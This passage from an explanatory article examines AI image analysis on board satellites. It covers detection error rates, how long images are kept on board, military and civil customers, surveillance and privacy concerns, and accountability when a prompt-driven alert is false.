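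Misses are easier to measure when the targets' positions are already known. Large ships, for example, broadcast their positions by radio, so an operator can compare the broadcasts with the model's answers. If the model found 90 of 100 known ships, the 95 percent margin of error on its detection rate would be about six percentage points either way. The rate might not hold for small boats or ships that have switched off their transmitters, which are often the ones a coastguard wants to find.

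Stored images can settle individual cases. Each satellite in the 26-satellite constellation collects up to 1,000 scenes a day at about 50 megabytes each, according to eoPortal. At that rate, a one-terabyte drive would hold about 20 days of scenes. If a fishing crew reported a spill within that time, the operator could find the relevant image on board and request it.

Such a satellite could also send a whole day's images over the hypothetical link in 67 minutes, or eight to nine passes. An operator with enough ground stations could send alerts immediately and all the images over the next day. This would keep most of the gain in speed and avoid the audit problem, but it wouldn't save bandwidth. A satellite that takes 10,000 large images a day couldn't do this.

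### Fires, ports and borders

The partners' first planned uses for the expanded Altair constellation include wildfire detection, disaster response, ship monitoring, and security for ports and critical infrastructure, according to Satellite Today. Fires are a good case for onboard alerts because they spread quickly, and ruling out a false alarm may take no more than a look at a second picture.

Loft is open about its military customers. Preston told ScienceAlert that the company is developing these abilities for civil, commercial and defence uses. Loft's June post names Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and the German AI company Helsing among its customers, and mentions a new facility in Colorado for classified US government missions. It also reports that software on Loft's satellites has tracked ships and detected radar jamming. Wall's *Loft Orbital Plans Multi-Sensor Satellite System With Helsing*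 reports that the two companies plan a constellation of their own, with launches from 2026.

Frequent pictures are valuable to armed forces because they give opponents less time to move or hide things. Defense One reports that Vantor believes its planned fleet could expose even fast and stealthy military manoeuvres. SSTL lists resistance to "target concealment" among the benefits of rapid revisits.

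Many prompts could serve either a civil or a security agency. An agency could use "Report any small, crowded boat in this area" to decide where to send a rescue ship, or a patrol to turn the boat back. The model's task is the same in both cases, so any limit on such uses would have to come from the operator's rules or the law.

ScienceAlert calls the potential level of surveillance concerning and raises "huge questions" about leaving high-stakes image interpretation to AI. Frequent satellite images can show how many cars are parked outside a clinic or a place of worship, when a crowd gathers in a square, and which farm has put up a new building. Unlike a street camera, they can't show faces. At one metre per pixel, a car is a few pixels long and a person is smaller than a pixel, and even the 20-centimetre images that Vantor plans could not show a face.

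People can already buy satellite pictures and look for such things, but the number of pictures and the time needed to examine them have limited these searches. An onboard model that accepts any prompt removes much of the second limit, because nobody has to hire analysts or train a detector before starting a new search.

Onboard analysis can also protect privacy. A satellite that sends down only reports of oil spills reveals less about everyone else than one that sends every picture to a permanent archive. This protection lasts only as long as the operator keeps to the original purpose, since they could use a new prompt to search the images still stored on board for something else.

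Responsibility for an error is harder to assign when several companies share a satellite. Hoban describes an "AI application store" where customers choose models from several providers and run them on the same satellites. If a false alert led a coastguard to board an innocent ship, the customer might have written a misleading prompt, the provider might have supplied a poor model, or the operator might have prepared the image badly. Adversarial prompts, which JPL has not tested, could also cause a false alert. To identify the cause, an investigator would need the prompt, the model version and the image.

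The ship's captain would need the image even more, because it is very hard to dispute a written description of a picture that no longer exists. An operator could reasonably require its satellites to keep the image each alert is based on until someone on the ground has a copy. A coastguard could also wait for the picture before sending a boat, which would add 7.7 seconds on the hypothetical link once a ground station was in view.
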